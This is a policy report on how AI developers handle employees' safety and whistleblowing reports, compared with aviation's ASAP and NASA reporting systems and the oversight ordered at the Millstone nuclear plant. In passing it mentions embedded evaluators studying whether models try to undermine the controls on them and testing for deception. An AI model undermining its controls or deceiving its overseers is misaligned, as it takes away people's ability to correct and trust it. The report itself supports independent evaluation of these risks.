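Compliance first has to decide whether to treat the report as misconduct or a safety concern. An intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct, but OpenAI also lists failure to follow the framework as an example of a safety concern. The manager will say that he interpreted the framework differently and didn't mean to break it, so her report will probably be treated as a safety concern, which has no deadline.

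Compliance then needs experts who understand the test, and some of them may have helped decide to skip it. The policy provides for a conflict-of-interest check in misconduct cases but doesn't mention one for safety concerns.

The reviewers then ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If the head of safety knew about the missing test and approved the release anyway, they can close the report without judging whether the model is safe. The rule is defensible, since Compliance staff are not well placed to overrule safety experts. But it helps the tester only if her superiors didn't know what she knew, not if they knew and disagreed with her.

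The policy does not require OpenAI to pause the release while Compliance considers the report. Even under the misconduct deadlines, OpenAI would aim to acknowledge her report by Thursday but might not give her the promised update until 27 days after the launch.

The process could also work well. Compliance might call a member of the Safety and Security Committee on Wednesday, and the committee might hold the release until someone runs the third test. The policy allows this, but it depends on one team's judgement during launch week.

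### Filing together

The policy neither provides for joint reports nor forbids them. Three testers could sign one message to Compliance, and each would have the same protection from retaliation as someone who reported alone. A colleague who only helped write the message would also have that protection.

Testers who draft a complaint together in a private group chat might be breaking a rule, because OpenAI's examples of security misconduct include the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels. Using the company's own systems would be safer, but managers may be able to read what the testers write there.

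A joint report can also weaken anonymity in a small team. If six people knew about the missing test and one reported it, a manager who suspects any one of them has a one in six chance of being right. If the report came from "three of us", the chance is one in two. The three might prefer to file separately, or to give their names and rely on a group being harder to dismiss.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

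The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index scored nine developers' reporting policies out of 10, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The scores combine 29 items, such as whether people who report concerns can appeal, and a company gets 0 for any item on which it has provided no information.

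Differences of a few tenths in the overall scores mean little. The index gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy explicitly offers it, and a 10 there would have raised the company's overall score to about 5.6. But OpenAI also received two 10s for replying promptly to people who file reports, and its deadlines for those replies don't cover safety concerns. Scoring both as 0 would lower the overall score by 0.8.

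Anthropic's public reporting policy is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). When Anthropic first published the reporting policy, AIWI pointed out that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because separate, unpublished policies covered other misconduct. An employee who thinks the framework itself is too weak has no breach to report. The reporting policy also protects less whenever Anthropic relaxes the framework, as in version 3.0, which weakened the company's promise to pause development.

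Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the framework. This officer therefore receives reports of breaches that it is the officer's own job to prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Anthropic's 2024 framework promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board, but the index gave the company 0 for having a separate route for complaints about senior executives.

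Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblowing policy. Google's public code of conduct describes channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, but most of the company's score in the index is based on answers it gave the researchers. Based on those answers, it received 10 for protecting people who go to the media as a last resort and 9 for stating that silence clauses can't block safety reports. Three months later, its London staff found lifetime bans on criticism in their contracts. Google may exempt safety reports from these bans, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the policy.

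Meta publishes a code of conduct and a harassment policy. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for staff to report catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Reports would go to an internal governance team, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who is in charge of building the models. xAI has no public reporting policy, though it has said that employees may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

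No developer in the index publishes figures on how staff use these channels or what happens to the reports. In *AI Companies*, a page from its campaign for more openness, AIWI calls on developers to publish the number of reports, the outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of reporters who later left. It cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, which found that 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

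Even a few numbers would help answer both of this subject's main questions. If OpenAI said that staff had raised 40 safety concerns in a year, that 6 had changed a launch, and that 3 of the 40 reporters had since left, outsiders could compare those departures with the turnover of similar staff who had reported nothing. The numbers would be small, and a company could make them look better by recording minor suggestions as concerns, but they would still be much better evidence than the wording of a policy.

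### Committees that could hear dissent

Staff who distrust Compliance may want to take a concern to a body with power over releases. In October, researchers dismissed by OpenAI described three bodies at the company as overseeing safety.

The most powerful safety committee is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors. OpenAI said in September 2024 that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. The committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, since a restructuring in October 2025. It's unclear whether the committee has ever delayed a release.

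The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's safety leaders, who review test results and safeguards and recommend whether a model is ready. Company leaders make the final decision and can override the group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. Much less is publicly known about the Mission Advisory Council.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
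| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | No, it can only advise them |
| OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Not directly, but it elects most of the board |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Apparently management; senior managers lead it | It reviews models, but its power to overrule executives is unclear |

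Meta and xAI are not known to have an equivalent body. Staff are not known to elect members of any body in the table. Members may listen carefully to employees but do not have to answer to them.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more independent than most directors. They are also far from day-to-day decisions. If an engineer persuaded them that an imminent release was reckless, they could replace directors who refused to act, but probably not before the release.

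No AI developer is known to have an independent ombudsperson. The index gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 10 each for an "ombudsperson channel", but it uses that term for a hotline that an outside contractor runs. At OpenAI, a message sent through such a hotline goes to Compliance. The contractor can't question a manager on the reporter's behalf or object if Compliance closes the case too soon.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

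Since October 2026, a few people who work for other organisations have had desks at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies brought them in to check safety claims, but staff might also tell them about a danger that managers had ignored.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. That gives employees advance permission to talk to METR, which is valuable given that Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over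 how he had talked to METR.

METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

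On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also offer employee-like access. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

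Apollo Research and Transluce each have a limited task at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could explain publicly what it was unable to examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

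Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The rules on talking to staff support his argument. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

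OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. A company can reasonably want to know who is discussing its secrets with outsiders, but employees who haven't been approved can't take a concern to Apollo in confidence, even though they are the most likely to need to.

METR's team at Anthropic is a more promising route. If an employee tells METR that a test was badly run, METR can examine the test and publish the criticism under its own name rather than hers. METR has already published uncomfortable findings. In November it assessed how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR reports that the results worried others in the field.

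METR can't stop a release, though, or represent an employee in a dispute with her manager. SB 53 doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee in California who tells only METR depends mainly on Anthropic's goodwill.

### When the company judges complaints against itself

The best argument for company-run channels is that they let the company act before any harm happens. A tester can show the compliance team her test results the day she sees them, without first asking a lawyer which parts are secret. A regulator would first have to learn what the test was, and the model might be in use by then. If a test was skipped, the company can also run it, whereas a journalist can only report that nobody did.

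Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that staff may be less likely to take their documents elsewhere if they have a channel they trust. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and obeying the law. Still, the finding suggests that a large number of reports is not a sign of a bad company.

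The objection is that executives have power over the people who review complaints against them. OpenAI's executives employ the Compliance team, choose the Safety Advisory Group and can override its advice. This hardly matters when someone reports a junior employee for fraud, because the company wants to know. But when someone reports that the chief executive is rushing a release, the reviewers owe their jobs to the executives accused. Most serious safety complaints at an AI developer are likely to be about senior people, because they decide when to release a model.

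Many insiders AIWI interviewed didn't know or understand their company's reporting system, and some suspected that using it would be futile or a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people it surveyed, and those who answer a whistleblower group may be more distrustful than their colleagues. According to Transformer, one AI company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, which probably didn't reassure its staff.

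Some of the evidence against internal channels is weaker than it looks. AIWI warns that internal reporting may raise the risk of retaliation, citing research that people who reported internally make up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most employees who report a problem tell their employer first. If 95% did so and everyone faced the same risk of retaliation, people who reported internally would make up 95% of the cases. A journalist writing in Transformer says that nearly all the whistleblowers he has worked with had first tried an official channel without success, but people whose employers fixed the problem had no reason to contact him.

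A developer could keep the speed and access to secrets that internal channels offer without being the only judge of staff reports. Anthropic could let staff whose reports it had rejected appeal to METR, which already sees much of the confidential material. OpenAI could let its safety staff elect a member of the Safety Advisory Group, and require the Safety and Security Committee to hear any objection from that member before a release. Neither company is known to have proposed such a change.

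## Aviation: safety reports judged jointly by airline, union and regulator

At the large AI developers, people who answer to management judge the concerns staff report. Many US airlines share this job with the regulator and a union. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an employee reports a mistake or a hazard, and a committee with a member from each of the three decides how to respond. American Airlines started the first of these programmes in 1994, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). An older scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, sends reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

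### The agreement and the committee

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. The current rules for the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) are in an FAA guidance circular, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). An airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement covering a group of staff, such as pilots or mechanics. The FAA's *About ASAP* lists the union as optional, and staff without one can have another representative. Since January 2026 a company has been able to cover all its employees with a single agreement, according to the FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026).

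The event review committee consists of an airline manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. They decide by consensus whether to accept a report and what to do in response. The result must fall within "each member's range of acceptable solutions", though nobody has to think it ideal. The FAA warns that a programme will fail if the members' bosses dictate their decisions. If the three can't agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides whether to accept the report.

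Since 2018, US law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it. The committee must exclude reports of reckless conduct, events outside the person's job, and anything that appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. It must also exclude reports of deliberate violations, with a narrow exception for pilots who break a rule in an in-flight emergency. It may exclude a report from someone who repeats an error that earlier retraining was meant to correct.

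The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The airline can't use the report to start or support disciplinary action either, and this usually holds even if the committee rejects the report. The main exceptions are reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification. The airline can still discipline an employee using information it obtained independently, and a dispute over this helped to end the programme at American Airlines in 2008.

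### One altitude error, from report to retraining

Suppose a controller clears a flight to climb to 12,000 feet. The captain sets 13,000 by mistake, her co-pilot doesn't notice, and the aircraft climbs too high before the controller calls. Errors like this, in altitude, course or speed, made up 25% of reports in the first half of 2025 in the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, which covers programmes at charter operators.

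After landing, the captain files a report. The airline's ASAP manager records it and sends it to the committee, with or without her name. The FAA inspector has to take part because the captain may have broken a regulation. The members look for grounds to exclude the report and find none, since she misdialled by accident. They may interview her. They can also invite the co-pilot to file his own report, and if he doesn't, they refer his possible violation to the FAA.

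The committee might agree that the captain should practise altitude checks in a simulator session. Once she has done so to the members' satisfaction, they close the report and tell her the outcome. The training should not appear in her personnel file. If she refuses the training, she loses her protection, and the FAA can investigate her.

The committee can decide what happens to the captain, but it can only advise the airline on how to run its flights. Suppose it finds that six other crews have made the same mistake and recommends a new checklist. The airline may adopt, change or decline the recommendation. If it declines, the ASAP manager must record the reason in the programme's database.

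### Why pilots would report to NASA and not to the FAA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

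The FAA launched its own reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that another body would have to receive the reports. The FAA agreed to pay NASA to run a new system, which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can use it.

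NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency protects the names of people who file safety reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and the date, which the reporter keeps as proof of having reported, and removes this information from its records. NASA later destroys the original report and puts anonymous versions of selected reports in a public database. The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that would identify the reporter. However, NASA passes reports of accidents to investigators.

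The FAA may still learn of her violation from someone else. It can then make a finding against her, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. She sent her report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

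| | ASAP | NASA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the report | The airline, a staff representative and the FAA | NASA's analysts |
| Protection from the FAA | No action on an accepted report | No fine or suspension if the reporter meets the four conditions |
| Protection from the employer | The airline can't base discipline on the report | Anonymity only |
| Power to fix the problem | Can require retraining and advise the airline | Can only alert the organisation responsible |

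### What the reports have changed

NASA's system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, and the total had passed 2.3 million. ASAP has also grown. In January 2009 it had 172 agreements at 73 airlines, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). The FAA's *ASAP Participants* (2021) has about 400 entries, some for different parts of the same company. They include Netflix and Starbucks, which fly corporate aircraft.

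Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert from NASA in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts were inconsistent and arranged a correction. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports, and the recipients decide whether to act. NASA also says its reports contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight.

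The Flight Safety Foundation and others have estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. AeroSafety World, the foundation's magazine, reports the estimate without explaining how they arrived at it. The estimate seems more plausible for skipped checklist items, which only the crew may know about, than for altitude errors, which a controller can see on radar.

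Whether the reports prevent accidents is much harder to tell, and NASA calls the number prevented "unknowable". If an airline averages one fatal accident every 20 years and ASAP halves the risk, the chance of a decade without a fatal accident rises from about 61% to 78%, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the programme worked. Researchers could pool data from many airlines, but they would have to separate ASAP's effect from that of better warning systems and training introduced over the same period.

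The number of reports is hard to interpret. NASA does not verify the reports in its *ASRS Database Online*, and *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against drawing statistical conclusions from their number alone. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* records 2,079 reports on 1,458 events. The foundation found a decline in reports encouraging but planned to check whether "Reporting Fatigue" was the cause.

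In 2009, government auditors found that staff at one airline had filed 310 reports in a quarter, which led to only three listed safety improvements. Altitude errors and missed checklist items kept reappearing in the FAA's quarterly summaries. The auditors thought repeated reports of the same problem would show that a programme was ineffective. That may be too harsh, because staff could have become more willing to report. The FAA could not tell which explanation was right, because its summaries gave little detail about the events and it did not analyse them nationally.

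### How four airlines lost their programmes

Delta's pilots withdrew from ASAP in December 2006. According to Delta's managers, the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, objected when the airline interviewed pilots who had filed reports and gave them check rides (extra flying tests). The airline saw these as corrective action, but the union said many pilots considered them punishment.

American's programme ended in October 2008, during contract negotiations, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) reported. The airline and its pilots' union could not agree on how far American could discipline a pilot for a reported event that it had also learned about independently. According to NBC DFW, the union accused American of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes. Pilots' programmes at Comair and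 US Airways also lapsed in late 2008 over the treatment of people who filed reports.

At the time, the airline, the union and the FAA all had to agree to renew a programme every two years, so a dispute could cause it to lapse. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought the problems probably wouldn't have arisen without that rule. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal because new people have to build new trust. Renewal gave the union a way to put pressure on an airline it thought was breaking the bargain. But if the union refused to renew, every pilot at the airline lost the programme's protection for new reports.

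Delta and its pilots agreed on a revised programme in January 2009. By May, US Airways had restored its programme and American was restoring its own. Delta and American appear on the 2021 list with their pilots and several other staff groups. The FAA has since replaced renewal with a review every two years. Any party can still withdraw at any time, but reports already under review keep their protection.

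The 2009 audit began with a different failure. In January 2006 a mechanic died at El Paso airport while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within a day the pilots asked their airline's ASAP committee to accept the accident, and it did. An FAA inspector thought this was wrong and complained through a confidential hotline. Having a regulator on the committee did not guarantee independence or keep the complaint confidential. The FAA's member, who had once flown for the same airline, passed the inspector's statement to the airline's and union's members.

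Courts can also order the release of confidential reports. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in August 2006, killing 49 people, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's ASAP reports because Congress had never passed a law protecting them. The FAA has kept extending protection from public disclosure, most recently in October 2026, when it protected information that companies share with a national safety partnership (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

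### Fear of retaliation among Boeing's engineers

ASAP mainly covers people who operate and maintain aircraft. The 2021 list names only two Boeing units, its flight-test unit and its executive flight department, so most of the engineers who judge whether a new design is safe had to rely on other channels.

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to Boeing employees, who act on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays them. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine this arrangement and Boeing's safety culture. The panel's 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers. They reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, ran seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews.

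In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. It doubted that Boeing's reporting systems ensured open communication without retaliation, and found that employees were confused about which system to use. Boeing had reorganised the management of the engineers who act for the FAA. The panel considered this an improvement but warned that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide layoffs.

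Two days later the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to fix its quality and safety problems, and Boeing delivered one at the end of May. In April the company had said that reports through Speak Up, its internal channel, had risen more than 500% since January. Staff may have trusted the channel more, and may also have been more worried because a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight that January.

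In April 2024, SPEEA, the engineers' union, accused Boeing of retaliating against two engineers who acted for the FAA. It said they had insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo some analysis for its 777 and 787 aircraft. By the union's account, the FAA backed them and Boeing redid the work, but both engineers then received poor appraisals. Boeing said it had investigated and found no evidence of retaliation. SPEEA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board to obtain the investigation report. The union could not prevent the appraisals, but it could demand Boeing's evidence. Nobody is known to have made a similar demand for the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

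In 2025 the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to certify on the agency's behalf. That September the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged conduct predates Boeing's plan, so it doesn't show whether the plan has worked.

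### What an AI developer could copy

The FAA can encourage pilots to report mistakes by offering not to take away their licences. AI researchers don't need a licence, so no regulator can make them the same offer. A researcher who admits a mistake mainly has to fear her employer, and disputes over how employers treated staff who reported mistakes shut down the four airline programmes.

A recognised union also gave pilots a committee member whom the airline did not choose, and the union could withdraw if it thought the airline was cheating. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not recognise unions for their researchers. They could let staff elect a representative instead, but that person would have less power to resist if management ignored the rules.

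Airlines can learn a lot from small errors because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft under the same rules. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026 alone. AI developers make small errors too, such as giving an agent too much access or running a test with the wrong settings. Several companies could pay a neutral body to collect and share anonymous reports of these errors, which the evaluators embedded at some developers don't do. Hiding reporters' identities would be harder than in aviation, since a description of an unusual experiment might point to a team of five.

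ASAP's rules might have helped Jasmine Wang, who says she reported herself to OpenAI for accidentally opening an executive's message. Under similar rules, OpenAI could not have used her report against her, although it could still have used access logs it found independently. Tomek Korbak's case would have been harder because he contacted METR on purpose, and the committee would have had to decide whether he knew he was breaking a rule.

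These schemes would help much less in a dispute over strategy. Suppose a researcher thinks a model needs another month of testing and the chief executive wants to release it on Friday. Neither has made an accidental error that a committee could forgive or correct with retraining. A committee modelled on ASAP could recommend a delay, but the company could decline and record its reason. When an airline declines, the FAA can read the reason and may have the power to act on it. An AI developer would face similar pressure only if someone outside the company had the right to see its reason and the power to stop the release.

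## Ombudspersons and concerns offices: the Millstone nuclear plant and the English health service

An ombudsperson hears concerns in confidence, explains the options and, if the employee agrees, raises the problem with someone who can fix it. Unlike an airline's safety committee, she does not decide what to do about a report. Employees can talk to her before deciding whether to file anything, but few will unless she is independent of the managers they want to talk about.

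### What makes an ombudsperson independent

Many employers' ombudspersons follow the standards of a professional body, the International Ombuds Association (IOA). According to its *Navigating the Revised IOA Standards of Practice*, an ombudsperson may hold no other post that compromises her independence, or that people could reasonably think does. She chooses her staff and runs her budget without undue influence. Outside her own office, she makes no policy and disciplines nobody. Under an older version of the standards, issued when the body was called the International Ombudsman Association, she reported to the highest possible level of the organisation and was kept separate from any compliance function. No AI developer is known to have such an ombudsperson.

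Ombudspersons offer nearly absolute confidentiality. UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice*, a summary for the university's staff and students, says that ombudspersons keep no permanent records and pass nothing on without permission, unless they see an imminent threat of serious harm. If a tester at an AI developer told an ombudsperson that a model due out on Friday could help someone make a virus, the ombudsperson would have to decide whether the threat was imminent enough to break confidentiality.

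The International Ombuds Association's standards are weakest on appointment. They require each ombuds programme to have a charter or similar document approved by the organisation's executives, whom the ombudsperson may later have to confront. A board could reduce this problem by appointing the ombudsperson for a fixed term and allowing only independent directors to remove her.

An ombudsperson is also neutral, so she can't argue an employee's case as a union representative would. Talking to her may not count as a protected disclosure either. California's SB 53 protects reports to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, and a true ombudsperson has no power to correct anything. The employee would probably have to make a second report to someone who has that power.

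### George Galatis and the fuel pool

Millstone is a nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, that had three reactors in the 1990s. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after it leaves a reactor, so plants store it in a pool of cooled water. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, realised that the plant routinely moved Unit 1's whole core into the pool when refuelling. The plant's safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only about a third of the core, after a longer wait. Moving all the fuel early shortened the shutdown and saved money, but the pool could boil if the cooling failed.

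Galatis pressed his managers, then went to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In August 1995, he and an activist group petitioned it to act. In March 1996, a *TIME* cover story reported that his appraisal had been downgraded and that the company had sent his personnel file to its lawyers. He seems to have been right about the fuel. NRC investigators found potential violations in Unit 1's refuelling and pool cooling in the autumn of 1995, according to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998).

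Other employees had similar trouble. An investigation file released by the NRC, with names blacked out, describes one who told a manager in writing that the company's answers about spent fuel were unsatisfactory. The employee later wrote that a task force wasn't addressing the concerns either, and took them to the company's Nuclear Safety Concerns Program, then to the NRC.

That programme was the company's own channel for such complaints, and the company knew it didn't work. Its internal studies had reached similar conclusions since 1991, including that management "tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns". The NRC knew too, because it had been receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone and had confirmed many of them. It had cited the company for violations, but little changed. According to a State of Connecticut report, a state council blamed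 both the company and the NRC in 1996 for failing to respond to employees properly and in time.

### The order of October 1996

By the time the NRC acted on the treatment of staff, all three reactors had shut down for technical reasons. Unit 1 stopped for refuelling in November 1995. Unit 2 stopped in February 1996 because debris could have blocked valves in its emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 stopped in March because some of its isolation valves did not meet the rules. In June the NRC put Millstone in a category of plants that need the commissioners' permission to restart.

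The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) required the company, before restarting any of the shut-down reactors, to write and carry out a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. The company also had to hire an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. The overseers could not have worked on the activities they were checking, and they could go anywhere on the site. They reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least once a quarter, so managers could not soften a finding before the regulator read it. The company had to respond to every recommendation.

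The order also required the overseers to encourage any employee who approached them with a concern to take it to the company and, if she refused, to the NRC. If she refused that too, they had to report the concern to the NRC themselves. They could keep her name from the company but not from the NRC. Apollo Research's team works under nearly the opposite rule when unapproved OpenAI staff approach it.

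The order did nothing for employees whom the company had already punished. In January 1999, the NRC's chairman named a judge to review dismissals at Millstone three years earlier, according to the agency's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999). The NRC's inspector general had questioned how the agency handled complaints about the dismissals.

### The consultants and the employee panel

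The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included a lawyer specialising in wrongful dismissal. Consultants have a reason to please the clients who pay them, so the contract barred Little Harbor from working for any Northeast Utilities plant for 12 months after the order ended, as Travers (1999) explains in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*. Shortly before the order ended, the company asked to drop this bar so that it could keep using the firm for periodic checks. NRC staff did not object, because they thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. But a consultant in a similar position could now hope that its own bar would be dropped too.

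Little Harbor interviewed workers from every department, 239 in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. It asked whether they would raise a concern and whether they trusted the company to handle it. It used the answers and what it saw on site to grade the plant on 12 features of a good safety culture. The grades ran from red, for a significant weakness, through three shades of yellow to green, for world class. Red and the lowest yellow were not good enough for a restart. Little Harbor also investigated disputed disciplinary cases and presented its results in public meetings near the plant.

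A separate Employee Concerns Oversight Panel, proposed by a task force of volunteers that included union members and contractors, represented the workforce. Its members ranged from hourly workers to managers, along with two consultants. It reported to the head of the nuclear business. The panel surveyed about 300 people each quarter, reviewed harassment cases and dismissals, and checked the office that investigated staff concerns. The company needed the panel's approval before restarting the plant.

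The panel took months to become useful. Most of its members were part-time until October 1997, and a year later NRC staff found it overstretched and thought its original role had been too broad. The company then gave it a narrower charter and moved its surveys elsewhere. An AI developer that asked a few researchers to do this work on top of their jobs could expect the same difficulty.

Millstone's most relevant idea for the disputes at OpenAI was probably its Executive Review Board. In the summer of 1997 the company took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided the action was inappropriate and reversed it. It set up the board to prevent a repeat. Four managers reviewed every proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal before it happened, asking whether it might be retaliation and whether it might frighten others into silence. The head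 of the employee panel attended but was not one of the four. A board like this can still make mistakes, but it would at least check, while the employee still had her job, how the company had treated others who broke the same rule.

### What the plant had to show before it restarted

The company set four tests for itself:

1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Managers evaluate, prioritise and resolve them effectively.
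3. The concerns office deals well with those that managers can't settle.
4. Managers find and fix the parts of the plant where people are afraid to speak.

On 7 April 1998 Little Harbor judged the plant acceptable on all four, and the employee panel approved a restart. In June the commissioners allowed Unit 3 to restart, and it did so in July, more than two years after it had shut down.

The evidence behind the grades was reasonably good, but some of it was weaker. The concerns office grew from three or four full-time staff to about 25, and 88% of the users contacted said they would use it again. The company also reported that the number of problem areas had fallen from 33 to 9, but NRC staff gave that number less weight because the company had changed its definition and no longer counted new problems that were caught early. The company had a strong incentive to improve its figures because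 it couldn't earn money until they improved.

There are also signs that raising a concern could now change decisions. Callan reports that NRC staff saw quality inspectors stop jobs over doubtful paperwork and the movement of heavy loads. All the inspectors interviewed said they would stop work if necessary, because they felt managers would support them.

The oversight ended in March 1999. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that four commissioners voted in favour and the chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, voted partly against. Travers had recommended closing the order but warned that the programmes still had "some fragility", particularly during a coming reorganisation. The NRC still intervenes over such problems. In 2026 it sent the nuclear company Holtec a "chilling effect letter" after an inspection found what the NRC (2026) calls a chilled work environment, where several people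 or groups are afraid to speak up.

### How the regulator treats its own dissenters

NRC engineers who think the agency has been too lenient or too strict with a plant can object to a draft through a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion, under rules last revised in July 2023 (NRC, 2023). One person or a group can file, and working on the objection counts as part of their job. Anyone who doesn't want to be named can ask a manager to file the objection and relay messages, but the programme doesn't accept fully anonymous objections.

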